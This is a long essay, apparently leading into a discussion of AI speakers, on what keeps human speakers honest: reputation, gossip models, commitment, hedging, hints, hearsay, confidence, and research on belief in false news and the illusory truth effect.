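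Reputation doesn't restrain everyone. In the experiment with 12 stories, 9 per cent of the people asked about their personal accounts would have shared every fake story for nothing, and their answers made up 37 per cent of all the "$0" answers. Similarly, in the surveys of everyday lying, a few people told most of the lies. Altay and colleagues suggest that some people share fake stories because they are funny, and that a few are partisan enough to care more about pleasing their allies than about seeming accurate. Many others don't realise that a story is fake.

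Wanting a good reputation may even lead people to spread false news. In *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback*, Asako, Kamijo and colleagues (2026) modelled people who pass on news without knowing how reliable their sources are. In the model, likes and critical comments teach people with poor sources to stop sharing. But fake news spreads more when people care about their reputation than when they care about accuracy, because they can't look well informed by staying silent.

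### Who keeps gossip honest?

Reputations spread through gossip, and Morin objected that gossip can be as false as any other talk. He thinks it may be even less trustworthy than ordinary statements, because its origin is often unknown.

Theorists have studied how much false gossip a community can tolerate, mostly with models of indirect reciprocity. In these models, one person helps another at a cost *c*, the other gains a larger benefit *b*, and third parties who have heard good things about the helper reward him later. Telling someone an inconvenient truth is one way to help at a cost, so the results are relevant to speech. Cooperation can last only if *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* measures how well reputations separate good people from bad. If a share *μ* of reputations are wrong, then *q* = 1 − 2*μ*, which is 1 when every reputation is right and 0 when reputations are no better than chance.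 If help costs 1 and is worth 3, cooperation can last only if fewer than a third of reputations are wrong.

Some models that include random mistakes support this. Giardini and Vilone (2016) found in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* that cooperation needs a great deal of gossip, but that dividing people into groups can reduce the effect of errors in passing it on.

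Deliberate lies do far more damage than random mistakes. In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) let dishonest gossip evolve in a model where gossip had kept reputations consistent despite random mistakes. Simulated individuals could report reputations truthfully, call everyone good, call everyone bad, or say the opposite of what they believed. At the start, at least 80 per cent were honest and at least 80 per cent cooperated. The researchers tested four rules for assigning reputations, running each 1,700 times under each set of conditions. Cooperation survived in at most 120 of each 1,700 runs, and under one rule it never survived.

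This happened because lying about others neither helped nor harmed the gossips. The number of honest gossips therefore drifted at random, and even they passed on lies they had heard. Once reputations stopped matching behaviour, selfish individuals took over. The simulation shows what happens when people keep track of who helps but not of who lies about it. Real gossips can lose their own credibility, and experiments can test whether that is enough to keep them honest.

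Fonseca and Peters (2017), in *Will Any Gossip Do?*, put 360 people into anonymous networks of 12 to play trust games, in which one player risks money in the hope that another will return some of it. Players changed partners each round but could pass on information about earlier ones. A fair amount of the gossip was inaccurate, largely because players wanted to punish people who had cheated them, but this did not reduce trust. When the experimenters made the gossip much less accurate, trust fell but stayed higher than with no gossip.

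In that experiment, players had little to gain by misleading one another. Peters and Fonseca (2020), in *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, therefore made some gossips compete with the people they were informing. Giardini and colleagues report that lies became twice as common but had no discernible effect on trust. Some of the lies exaggerated how well a partner had behaved. When gossips weren't competing, investors who acted on such exaggerations about trustworthy partners earned about as much as those who heard the truth, but they earned less when gossips were competing.

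These networks tolerated much more lying than the simulation did, though an hour of play leaves little time for dishonesty to spread. It is less clear whether honest gossips benefit. In *Is It Costly to Deceive?*, Fonseca and Peters conclude that people are good at detecting gossips' lies but may not reward honesty. If they don't, the weakness that destroyed cooperation in the simulation may exist in real groups too.

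Listeners can also compare several accounts. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* considers this safeguard alongside the bonds between gossips and their audience. If each of three acquaintances has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about the mechanic, and they judge independently, the majority is wrong only 22 per cent of the time, or 16 per cent with five acquaintances. Asking more acquaintances doesn't help if they all heard the story from the same angry customer.

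So gossip can solve Morin's problem without being perfect, but people need a way to check it without relying on more gossip. The customer who has seen her old brake pads has such a check. Her friends can trust her more next time if the mechanic overcharges them too.

### Lending a reputation to strangers

Gossip works less well in large populations. According to the John Templeton Foundation, a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues found that gossip between random pairs can support cooperation as well as gossip from one central source if the group is small enough. In an infinitely large group, gossip between pairs faded without producing agreement about who was good.

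An institution can be the central source of information about a speaker. Sperber and colleagues expect people who are wary of one another to develop social mechanisms for vigilance as well as psychological ones, and professional licensing is one such social mechanism. A patient who sees a doctor once, in a strange city, knows nothing about her. But a licensing body has checked her training, keeps a record under her name and can stop her from practising if complaints prove justified. The patient needs to trust only the licensing body, whose track record he can learn about from many other people.

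A licence can also deter lies that are very unlikely to be discovered. If a doctor would gain £1,000 by recommending a useless treatment, and losing her licence would cost her £1 million, the lie loses her money on average once the chance of exposure exceeds one in a thousand. That holds even if she never sees the patient again, because losing her licence would end her work with all her other patients.

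Peer review does something similar for scientific claims. Before a journal publishes a paper, its editor asks other specialists to look for mistakes that most readers couldn't find. Publication puts the journal's reputation behind the paper as well as the author's, and leaves a permanent record of who claimed what. But reviewers seldom repeat the experiments, so they are better placed to catch bad reasoning than invented data. Institutions also have their own interests. A profession that polices itself may protect its members, and a journal may be slow to admit an embarrassing mistake.

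### When reputation doesn't reward the truth

Even a well-informed audience won't always reward truthful speakers. Sperber points out that some lies are more credible than some truths, so a speaker who wants people to believe her may do better by lying. Morin's argument implies that some lies will never be discovered, and a speaker who can tell which ones has no reputational reason to avoid them.

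Audiences also want things other than accuracy. Powerful people, in Sperber's example, may care as much about loyalty as about credibility, so speakers gain by flattering them even when the flattery misleads them. Giardini and colleagues cite a study of texts on 153 cultures, which found that the qualities people build reputations on vary substantially. They also note that the same act can give someone a good reputation within her group and a bad one outside it. A false story about a rival group may therefore improve the teller's standing among her friends. The readers in the fake-news experiments did punish falsehoods that suited their side, but they were rating unfamiliar sources to whom they owed no loyalty.

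Finally, listeners can't always ignore someone who has lied to them, because, as Sperber observed, every speaker knows some things that nobody else does. A woman whose brother has lied to her about money still has to ask him how he is feeling, and she has good reason to believe his answer. Listeners who adjust their trust by topic won't trust even a perfectly truthful speaker on everything, and they will seldom stop trusting an occasional liar altogether. Sperber concludes that always telling the truth, however admirable, brings a speaker no particular advantage.

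## What does a speaker take on by asserting something?

A false claim damages the right person's reputation only if people agree on who claimed what. When a mechanic says "The brakes are safe", he makes a definite claim that his customer can hold against him if the brakes fail. According to the commitment account, to assert something is to make oneself answerable for its truth.

The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that someone who asserts a claim undertakes to justify it if challenged, and permits others to rely on it and refer challenges back to the speaker. In 2019 Bart Geurts defended a broader version, on which a speaker who performs any speech act makes a commitment to a particular hearer to act in line with some content. A mechanic who has called the brakes safe can't then refuse to ride in the car, or bill the customer for urgent brake repairs, without explaining himself. *Intention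 and commitment in speech acts* (Harris 2019) contrasts this with intentionalism, the view that a speech act is a matter of intending to affect the hearer in some way. An intentionalist can still accept that speakers become answerable for what they assert, and honesty depends on their being answerable.

Saying "The brakes are safe" still takes no effort, but the mechanic who says it has more to lose if he is wrong than if he had kept quiet. The economist Thomas Schelling used "commitment" for moves of roughly this kind. *A commitment account of norm externalisation* (Khan, 2025) gives Schelling's standard example, a driver in a game of chicken who tears off his own steering wheel. He can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Words don't bind anyone that tightly, and the mechanic can still lie, but Khan follows Schelling in thinking that the loss he risks can be to his reputation.

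Commitment also ties a particular claim to a particular speaker, which reputation alone can't do because it is a general estimate of a person. If one garage vouches for a car's brakes and another for its tyres, the first garage is accountable if the brakes fail.

### One message in four forms

The customer asks whether her car is safe for a long drive. The mechanic could answer in at least four ways, and what he is responsible for depends on which he chooses.

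| What he says | What he answers for | What he can say if the brakes fail |
|---|---|---|
| "It is safe." | That the car is safe | "I had good reason to think so." |
| "I think it is safe." | That this is his honest opinion | "I told you I wasn't certain." |
| "I was told it is safe." | That somebody told him so | "I only passed it on." |
| "My sister drove it to Leeds yesterday." | That she drove it there | "I never said it was safe." |

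The boundaries are less clear-cut than in the table. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) report in *Speaker trustworthiness* that people consistently rank "sure" as more confident than "think", and "think" as more confident than "suppose". They also cite the view that someone who says "I suppose" or "I guess" isn't asserting the claim at all. The hearsay answer passes responsibility to an unnamed person the customer can't question. It also suggests the mechanic has no better information, so it is misleading if he inspected the brakes himself.

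Philosophers disagree most about hints. Elizabeth Fricker holds that speakers take on "overt, full and undeniable responsibility" only for what they explicitly state. Jörg Meibauer thinks a deliberately false hint is a lie, and that speakers are as committed to what they imply as to what they say.

Hedging is safer, but the mechanic may still say outright that the car is safe, probably because customers believe him more readily when he does. Suppose he gains 10 whenever the customer believes him. She believes "It is safe" nine times in ten and "I think it is safe" six times in ten, so he gains an extra 3 on average by speaking plainly. If he is found wrong, he loses 18 after the plain answer and 6 after the hedged one, a difference of 12. He should then speak plainly only if his chance of being found wrong is below 3/12, or one in four.

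A speaker's choice of words tells the listener something about how sure he is. But if she believed hedged claims as often as plain ones, he would always hedge. And if a plain falsehood hurt him no more than a hedged one, he would always sound certain. *Saying, presupposing and implicating* (Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues, 2018) makes the second point, that unless commitment has a downside, everyone will commit as strongly as possible and listeners will stop taking notice.

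### Confident speakers lose more when they are wrong

At least in experiments, people trust confident speakers less than unconfident ones when both turn out to be wrong. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, gave participants the same advice from two people, one confident and one not. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but they trusted the unconfident one more after learning that the advice was bad. When Mazzarella and colleagues repeated the comparison with 37 people, 73 per cent chose to punish the confident speaker and 84 per cent preferred to trust the unconfident one in future.

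To test whether people just resent anyone who gives them bad advice, Vullioud and colleagues also had participants choose between advisers who differed in competence. Participants followed the more competent adviser, as they had followed the more confident one, but when the advice proved bad, he lost less trust than the confident adviser did. The result fits the idea that confidence works as a pledge. It can also be explained more simply, because one mistake is weak evidence against someone with other signs of competence.

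Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues explain the penalty by what listeners infer about a speaker's calibration, meaning how well her confidence matches how often she is right. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) presented participants with two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one unconfident. According to The Psychologist, participants at first found the confident witness more credible, but this reversed when they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about a side issue, what they were doing earlier that day. On this explanation, listeners needn't want to punish a speaker who was sure and wrong. They give her confidence less weight next time because she is probably sure too easily.

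Either way, the overconfident speaker ends up worse off, which is enough to deter overconfidence. But listeners need to see how the speaker's confidence compares with the facts. Earlier experiments by Paul Price and Eric Stone had given different results, possibly because their participants had to work harder to make that comparison. Young children don't seem to make it at all. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (Tenney, Small and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments in which five- and six-year-olds considered both an informant's confidence and her accuracy, but only adults judged her less favorably when the two didn't match.

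### Answering for the truth, or for one's reasons

A confident speaker can be wrong without losing credibility. In 2008 MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had participants choose between two opposing witnesses, and found that credibility depended on whether the witnesses had been justified in believing what they said. In an example from Pozzi and Mazzarella, a witness confidently names the passenger in a crashed car and is wrong, because the man he saw was the passenger's identical twin. Another witness confidently names the right passenger, but camera footage shows that he could only have seen the back of the man's head.

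In their experiments, confident speakers who had been wrong regained trust if they had strong evidence, while those who had been right lost trust if their evidence was weak. Markus Kneer had similarly found that people think it acceptable to assert a false belief held for good reasons, but unacceptable to assert a belief held without good reasons.

In practice, people seem to demand an explanation when a speaker says something false, and good evidence can satisfy them. A mechanic who wrongly said the brakes were sound can show the customer the readings from a proper test. This complicates the idea that a speaker answers for the truth of an assertion, but it is sensible, since nobody can guarantee to be right. A liar can exploit it by inventing evidence as well as conclusions, though that gives others more details to check.

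Speakers can also convey confidence through their voice. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, played 20 French speakers 880 pairs of invented words with randomly altered pitch, loudness and speed. In one session the listeners chose the voice that sounded more certain, and in another the one that sounded more dishonest. They relied on much the same vocal pattern for both judgements, and a falling pitch made a voice sound surer and more honest. Gestures, facial expressions and posture also convey confidence, but Pozzi and Mazzarella note that these are usually vaguer than cues in speech, so people treat them as less committing. A salesman who nods and looks confident may gain some of the benefit of confidence and still be able to object that he never said he was sure.

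### Does an honest speaker pay anything?

In 2009 the philosopher Mitchell Green argued that assertions are handicaps, like the peacock's train. A speaker who breaks the norms of assertion, for instance by asserting something without believing it on very good evidence, risks losing credibility. Green thinks this risk makes an assertion strong evidence that the speaker believes what she says.

Peter Graham's 2020 reply agreed with Green that speakers risk losing credibility, but denied that this risk is a handicap. A peacock with excellent genes still has to carry his train, whereas an honest speaker loses no credibility by speaking. A handicap also displays the quality it uses up. Someone who buys an expensive truck just to fetch groceries shows that he has money to waste, but nobody proves he is credible by wasting his credibility. Graham therefore classes the norms of assertion as deterrents.

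Graham is right if the test is who gets penalised. The experiments on confidence qualify this, since participants penalised speakers for being wrong even when nothing showed that they had lied. An honest person who asserts enough things will sometimes be wrong and be penalised for it. But she is penalised only for her mistakes, which good evidence can reduce, and not for the many true things she says.

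A later reply accepts Graham's correction and examines how far deterrents can keep speakers honest. In its example, Alf wants his friend Betty to invest in his bakery, and he knows whether the market is good. If it is bad, he still gains by telling her it is good. Betty can believe him or check, but checking takes effort, and so does punishing him. If Alf never lied, checking would waste Betty's time, so she would stop. Once she stopped, he would gain by lying. In the only equilibrium, he sometimes lies and she sometimes checks.

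In that equilibrium, Betty may learn very little from what Alf says. Suppose a good decision gives Betty a payoff of 1, checking lowers her payoff by 0.2, punishing Alf lowers it by 0.4, and the market is good with probability 0.66. Alf then calls the market good in about 98 per cent of the cases where it is bad. Hearing him call it good raises Betty's estimate of the probability that it is good from 0.66 to only 0.6644. A harsher punishment wouldn't make Alf more honest, because Betty would respond by checking less often.

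The reply admits that these numbers are rather extreme, and the result depends heavily on them. If checking cost 0.02 and punishing 0.1, Alf would lie in fewer than 7 per cent of the bad cases, and his word would raise the probability to about 0.97. Everyday checking often takes even less effort. A customer whose brakes fail learns the truth without deciding to investigate, and she can easily take her car elsewhere. When a lie is exposed in this way, the listener has no checking to give up, and a large enough loss to the speaker can keep him honest all the time.

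The reply also suggests that guilt, unlike deterrents, can make checking unnecessary. If Alf would feel so bad about lying that he never does it, and Betty knows this, she needn't check what he says. The reply calls guilt "handicap-like" because a liar feels it however the listener responds. But honest speakers feel no guilt, so guilt doesn't fit the peacock model either. A speaker like Alf is closer to the imaginary animal of Lachmann and colleagues, which would lose nothing by making a true display but would die if it made a false one.

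### Hints

Speakers who want to mislead without being held responsible can imply something false and later deny that they meant it. Mazzarella and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Paul Grice. Mary suspects her husband of an affair and asks her friend Susy what she thinks. Susy answers, "I saw your husband with a woman the other day at the cinema." Susy knew the woman was his sister. She can say she never meant to suggest an affair, and her words are consistent with that, but Mary is unlikely to believe her. Deniability is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how plausible another reading was at the time.

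Steven Pinker thinks people hint at bribes and threats so that they can deny making them. A driver who suggests to a police officer that it might be best to "take care of it here" has made an offer that a corrupt officer will understand but an honest one will find hard to prove.

Mazzarella and colleagues tested whether hinting protects a speaker. They asked participants to imagine arriving to give a presentation and finding the projector gone. One colleague, Adam, says that Louis removed it and that it is at the central office. Another, Joe, says only that Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday. It later turns out that somebody had misplaced the projector and Louis had used a different one. To measure punishment, the researchers asked participants which colleague should get a demeaning project. To measure trust, they asked which one participants would ask to recommend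 a kindergarten.

In other versions, a colleague presupposed the false claim, meaning he took it for granted. For example, someone who says "It was Louis who removed the projector" presupposes that somebody removed it. The table shows how often participants picked the second speaker in each pair.

| First speaker and second speaker | Participants | Trusted the second | Punished the second |
|---|---|---|---|
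| Stated it, hinted it | 41 | 73% | 37% |
| Presupposed it, hinted it | 39 | 77% | 51% |
| Stated it, presupposed it | 43 | 58% | 49% |

Only the two preferences for trusting the speaker who hinted were statistically significant. In a repeat of the first comparison with 50 people, 70 per cent chose to trust that speaker, and participants split evenly on whom to punish. Presupposing a claim gave speakers no detectable protection, and in a further experiment 151 participants divided almost exactly evenly between speakers who stated a claim and speakers who presupposed it.

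So the speaker lost less trust by hinting, though it is unclear how much less. Participants had to choose between the two colleagues, so the hinter may have lost a lot of trust and still been chosen. Joe's words were also true, while Adam had said two false things, so some participants may have preferred Joe because he got his facts right, although a good hint usually consists of something true.

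*Commitment and communication* argues from three further studies that explicit speech commits people no more than implied meaning does. The two sets of results may be compatible if some hints are clearer than others. Susy's hint is so plain that Mary would hold her to it, but Joe might really have been offering a clue.

### "Someone told me"

Claiming to have heard something from somebody else is another way to keep a distance from it. Giardini, Fitneva and Tamm (2019), in *Someone told me*, asked 750 speakers of English, Italian, Estonian and Turkish to imagine looking for childcare. They had found out for themselves that the Blue Centre was better than the Red Centre. A friend or an acquaintance with twins then asked which was better, and places at the Blue Centre were either plentiful or scarce. (English and Italian speakers also answered three similar questions, about a scholarship, a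 car dealer and a concert.)

Participants chose among four answers, each of which named the right or the wrong centre and presented this as either the speaker's own knowledge or hearsay. In English, the hearsay version began "I do not know exactly, but someone told me". Estonian and Turkish can mark hearsay by the form of the verb.

Around nine answers in ten were true. But people who chose a false answer were much more likely to present it as hearsay. The odds of hearsay were 21.4 times as high for false answers as for true ones in English, 8.4 times in Estonian, 7.8 in Italian and 3.1 in Turkish. Given how often English speakers chose hearsay overall, this implies they attached it to roughly 78 per cent of their lies and 14 per cent of their true answers. For Turkish speakers, the figures are about 50 and 24 per cent.

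So few people lied that these figures are imprecise, and the true English ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 56. The conversations were also imaginary, and participants couldn't say "I don't know" or change the subject. Still, the same tendency appeared in four languages, and in two of them it was stronger when people had more to lose. Italians' odds of choosing hearsay rose 28-fold when they lied to a friend and about threefold when they lied to an acquaintance. Estonians who lied to a friend always chose hearsay.

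In each of these lies, the speaker had found out the facts for herself, so her claim to have heard otherwise from someone else was also false. She added this second lie to protect herself from the consequences of the first. The friend may soon discover that the Red Centre is worse, but can hardly show that nobody recommended it.

### Do listeners discount what a speaker could deny?

Deniability undermines commitment only if listeners believe deniable messages about as readily as plain ones. Listeners believe hedged claims less readily, so a speaker who hedges gives up some influence in return for safety. Participants followed the confident adviser more often than the unconfident one, and Pozzi and Mazzarella cite several studies in which people preferred speakers who made outright assertions to those who added phrases such as "as far as I know".

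Hints may carry a similar penalty, because listeners can miss them. In the main experiment by Mazzarella and colleagues, only 80 of the 210 people who read a hint agreed that the speaker had meant to convey the false claim. But participants answered this question after learning that the claim was false, and some may have reinterpreted the hint charitably.

Anne Reboul expects the opposite effect. She proposes that implicit communication evolved because it helps people manipulate one another, since listeners are less critical of a message that the speaker hasn't committed to. Her proposal has some merit, because a listener who draws a conclusion herself, as with Barbara's remark about Steve's trips to New York, may judge it by how well it fits what she knows and forget to ask why the speaker supplied the clue. To test this, researchers would have to compare how much people believe a hint with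 how much they believe a plain statement of the same claim, before they learn whether the claim is true. The experiments by Mazzarella and colleagues measured only what happened after people learned this. Giardini and colleagues included no listeners, so their results show only that speakers expect hearsay to protect them.

Listeners can also question the speaker, an option these experiments left out. The customer who hears that the mechanic's sister drove to Leeds can say, "So are you telling me it's safe?" If the mechanic says yes, he has committed himself, and if he avoids the question, she has reason to get the brakes checked. Asking "Who told you?" does the same for hearsay, because the speaker has to either name someone the listener can ask or admit that he can't.

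## When do people believe falsehoods told by other people?

Even careful listeners can believe a plausible lie. A respectable-looking man once stopped Hugo Mercier in the street, said he was a hospital doctor who had lost his wallet, and asked for twenty euros for a cab. He gave Mercier a business card and said a secretary would wire the money back. Mercier paid, then found that neither the doctor nor the secretary existed. He tells this story, quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, at the start of a book arguing that people are much harder to fool than most of us think.

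### Why Mercier thinks people are hard to fool

Mercier begins *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) with evidence against his own view. Under British rule, some of the Xhosa of South Africa killed their cattle and burned their crops because they believed this would raise a ghost army to drive the British out. In 2016 Edgar Maddison Welch walked into a pizzeria in Washington with an assault rifle, looking for children rumoured to be captives in the basement. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people had to say which of three lines was as long as another one. They got this easy question wrong more than 30 per cent of the time when the experimenter's accomplices had answered first, sometimes all giving the same wrong answer.

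Asch's result is weaker evidence of gullibility than it looks. A textbook that Mercier quotes describes people following the group even when they realise it is wrong, which would mean they said something they didn't believe.

Mercier's main evidence, given in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), is that mass persuasion usually fails, whether through propaganda, political campaigns or advertising. People reject messages that clash with their existing beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or gives good arguments. In a review for UnHerd, Harkness (2020) reports Mercier's view that Nazi propaganda did not fool most people. Advertising can pay for itself without persuading anyone of much. A shopper choosing between two nearly identical toothpastes loses nothing by picking the one with the nicer advert, and the manufacturer gains a sale.

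He also thinks our ancestors did not start out gullible and slowly become sceptical. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he points out that chimpanzees usually ignore a person who points to help them find something. They have little reason to trust one another, so they learn little from one another. If our ancestors were like them, vigilance let people believe more of what they were told, because they could reject the messages that would have hurt them. This fits a finding by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi, mentioned by Harkness, that the participants who trusted others most were also the best at working out whom to trust.

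### Beliefs that people don't act on

Many false beliefs spread anyway. Mercier's explanation is that people hold most of them "reflectively", meaning that the beliefs have little effect on what else they think and do. An employee who sees his boss shredding documents will probably keep quiet for fear of losing his job, but people who say that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 say so in public and don't seem to expect the CIA to come after them. Welch did what would make sense if the rumour were true, but hardly anyone else who repeated it did anything similar.

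If a belief changes nothing in someone's life, she has little reason to check it carefully, so accepting it isn't much of a failure of vigilance. But failing to act on a belief doesn't show that it has no effect. Many smokers sincerely believe that smoking will harm them. Some false beliefs also have serious effects, as the Xhosa case shows. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2023) cites several recent studies as evidence that misinformation can be harmful, for instance by changing how people look after their health. The disagreement is still open, and Mercier and the social psychologist Sander van der Linden argued about it in Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024).

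Fraud is harder for Mercier to explain away, since its victims do act on what they believe. The reviewer at Traditions of Conflict agrees that people aren't gullible in general but thinks Mercier underrates deception. If people resist messages that don't fit their views, a deceiver can offer them one that does. Vigilance may even lead to more elaborate deceptions, because a performer has to do more to convince a wary audience.

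Both could be right, because a fraudster can make a living by fooling a tiny share of the people he contacts. If he emails a million people and one in 10,000 loses £500 to him, he makes £50,000, even though 99.99 per cent of the recipients weren't fooled. A politician who persuaded the same share of voters would get almost nothing for his campaign spending.

### How well people judge the news

Mercier thinks people today more often reject accurate information than accept falsehoods. Those who believe false things about vaccines or elections have nearly all heard the correct version somewhere. Pfänder and Altay (2025) tested this idea in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* by pooling 67 articles that reported 303 effects from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In nearly all the experiments, each participant rated the accuracy of some true news and some news that fact-checkers had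 found false.

On average, participants rated true news 1.12 standard deviations higher than false news. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random true story would get a higher rating than a random false one about 79 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives about 56 per cent for the people who judged liars by their manner in Bond and DePaulo's review. News is easier to judge because it offers better clues. For example, false stories tend to be more surprising and sensational. Readers also distrust the outlets that publish the most false news, although participants did no better when they could see the source.

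Participants also erred more by doubting true news than by believing false news. Pfänder and Altay compared how far ratings of true news and ratings of false news were from a perfect score. Someone who accepts 50 per cent of true stories and 20 per cent of false ones is off by 50 points on true stories and 20 on false ones, so she leans towards scepticism by 30 points. The average lean was small, at 0.32 standard deviations. Where they had data on individuals, 80 per cent of people rated true news higher than false news, and 59 per cent leaned towards scepticism.

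People judging news stories tend to err toward disbelief, the opposite of the truth bias they show when judging strangers' statements. Pfänder and Altay suggest that people expect less honesty from the news than from one another. Many of the experiments also presented the stories as Facebook posts, and people were more sceptical of headlines that came with pictures.

People were about equally good at telling true news from false whether or not it suited their politics, but they were much more sceptical of news that favoured the other side. They leaned towards believing news that favoured their own side by 0.20 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. This gives only slight support to the idea that a deceiver can overcome people's scepticism by telling them what they want to hear.

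The result depends heavily on which false stories the researchers chose. Most took them from fact-checking websites, which may pick claims that are unusually easy to recognise as false. Three of the articles used headlines collected as news outlets published them. Their 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards believing too much. Being asked about accuracy may also have made participants more careful than they are when scrolling through a feed. In the whole analysis, 88 per cent of participants came from the United States or Europe.

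### Which mistake matters more

Doubting true news could do more damage than believing false news, even if people did both at the same rate, because there is much more true news. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, estimate that about 5 per cent of the news people see in the United States and Europe comes from unreliable sources. From earlier experiments, they assume that people accept 60 per cent of true news and 30 per cent of false news. On these figures, someone who sees 100 stories would reject 38 true ones and accept one or two false ones.

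| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 95 true stories | 57 | 38 |
| 5 false stories | 1.5 | 3.5 |

She accepts 57 true stories, rejects 38, and believes 1.5 false ones. Acerbi and colleagues score her by subtracting the false stories she accepts from the true ones, which gives 55.5. Her score would rise by 1.5 if she believed no false stories, or if she accepted 61.6 per cent of true stories instead of 60. (Their simulations put the equivalent improvement at one percentage point rather than 1.6.) They conclude that more effort should go into raising trust in reliable news, but they don't want existing efforts against misinformation to stop, since these may be part of the reason misinformation is rare.

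The main weakness of this argument is that it counts every story equally. The two kinds of mistake would do equal harm in total only if believing a false story were about 25 times as harmful as rejecting a true one. Acerbi and colleagues think this unlikely, because a true story could counter each false one, and accepting the correction would do as much good as believing the falsehood does harm. But most true stories don't correct anything dangerous. Wrongly doubting a report about a footballer's transfer does almost no harm, while wrongly believing that a medicine is poisonous can be fatal. The 5 per cent figure also leaves out personal posts, group chats and memes, and the share may be higher in poorer countries.

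As with lie detection, a reader who believes every story does well when most stories are true. Someone who accepted all 100 stories would be right about 90 of them. But if every reader did this, publishers would have less reason to keep the news accurate.

### Repetition and ease of reading

People are more likely to believe a statement if they have come across it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, which goes back to Hasher and colleagues in 1977, participants see a list of statements and later judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. They rate the repeated ones as truer (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025). *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier analysis by Dechêne and colleagues put the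 difference between repeated and new statements at about half a standard deviation, although many of the older papers reported too little to calculate it exactly.

Gilbert's theory could explain why people are more likely to believe repeated statements. If people automatically believe whatever they understand, they may have believed the statements the first time. *Illusory implications* describes a rival account based on fluency, the feeling that something is easy to take in. On this account, repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

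If fluency explains why repeated statements seem truer, anything that makes a statement easier to read should have the same effect. In an experiment described in *Processing of veracity cues*, Reber and Schwarz printed statements in black or yellow on a white background. Readers judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the more legible black ones more often, whether or not they were true. But *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* notes that results for visual contrast have been mixed, while the effect of repetition is very robust. Repetition may therefore work partly in other ways, such as by making people remember that they have heard the claim somewhere.

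Relying on familiarity is often sensible. Suppose a quiz contains 100 statements, half of them true. A contestant has already heard 25 of the 100 in everyday conversation, where four in five statements she hears are true. So 20 of the 25 familiar statements are true, which leaves 30 true statements among the 75 unfamiliar ones. If she knows nothing else, she should accept the statements that seem familiar, since 80 per cent of them are true, compared with 40 per cent of the others.

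Now suppose an experimenter read her those 25 statements last week, having made sure that half of them were false. They feel just as familiar, but their familiarity is not evidence that they are true. Familiarity is an unreliable cue whenever someone can repeat falsehoods as easily as truths, as advertisers can. Ease of reading is also unreliable when anyone can get smooth prose from a language model.

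People judge whether a statement is true partly by its familiarity, but they also use other cues. The effect of familiarity can disappear when experimenters tell participants to concentrate on accuracy. In an experiment reported in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants relied on whether a statement came from an expert and ignored pictures that should have made it easier to process. Unkelbach and Greifeneder had earlier found that repetition and advice independently affected people's judgements, so a good source doesn't cancel the effect of repetition.

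### When vigilance fails

Listeners are most likely to believe falsehoods about subjects they know little about, because they have nothing to check a claim against. Researchers who study how repetition affects belief often choose obscure statements because they expect the effect to be largest there. The experiments with newly published headlines may be another example, since participants had little time to learn about the events. But knowledge doesn't always protect people. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) revisits a finding by Fazio and colleagues that repetition makes claims more believable even to people with relevant knowledge. This could happen if people judge a claim by how easily they take it in, without recalling what they know. Coherence checking would then miss the conflict, because it uses only the beliefs that come to mind.

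Vigilance also fails when listeners never find out that they were wrong, or find out too late. The Xhosa learned that the prophecy was false only after they had destroyed their food. In 2017 and 2018, three writers sent hoax papers to journals in gender studies and related fields. Levy reports that when the hoax ended, journals had accepted seven of the 20 papers and rejected six. Some of the papers contained made-up data, which reviewers had to take on trust. Editors turned down all the first submissions without sending them to reviewers, and the hoaxers succeeded only after rewriting papers in response to comments. The editors got no such feedback about the hoaxers until one journal and some reporters tried to confirm an author's identity.

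A speaker's motive can put listeners on guard, as it did in the experiment with the chocolate-milk lobbyist, but only if they notice it. Samuel Thompson, who worked the streets of New York and Philadelphia around 1850, was the first person to be called a "con man". He greeted well-off strangers as if he knew them, remarked on how little people trusted one another, and bet that they wouldn't trust him with their watch. Handing it over then seemed like a test of manners, which hid the fact that he wanted the watch. Mercier thinks that some victims had doubts but didn't act on them, partly because they were afraid of causing a scene, and that the fake doctor fooled him in the same way.

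Some speakers don't notice their own motives. A car salesman who says "This car would be great for you" may believe it, though he would be slower to believe it if he weren't paid to sell the car. If he does believe it, he isn't lying, so the buyer can't catch him in a lie.

A source that a group already trusts can get past several of these defences at once. People judge the same claim to be truer when it comes from an expert, as *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* notes, and they are usually right to. The invented anthropology professor on Twitter was active in debates about gender and race, and the neuroscientist behind her ran an organisation for women in science. Followers often disagreed with the professor's opinions, but they didn't know that her creator gained from having a second voice supporting her. Another clue was that one account sometimes answered questions meant for the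 other, and some people had long distrusted the neuroscientist. A geneticist who had helped to spread the professor's posts later apologised for not supporting the women who had raised doubts. Followers could see that many others believed in the professor, but none of them had met her.

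## Which safeguards on human speech apply to an AI speaker?

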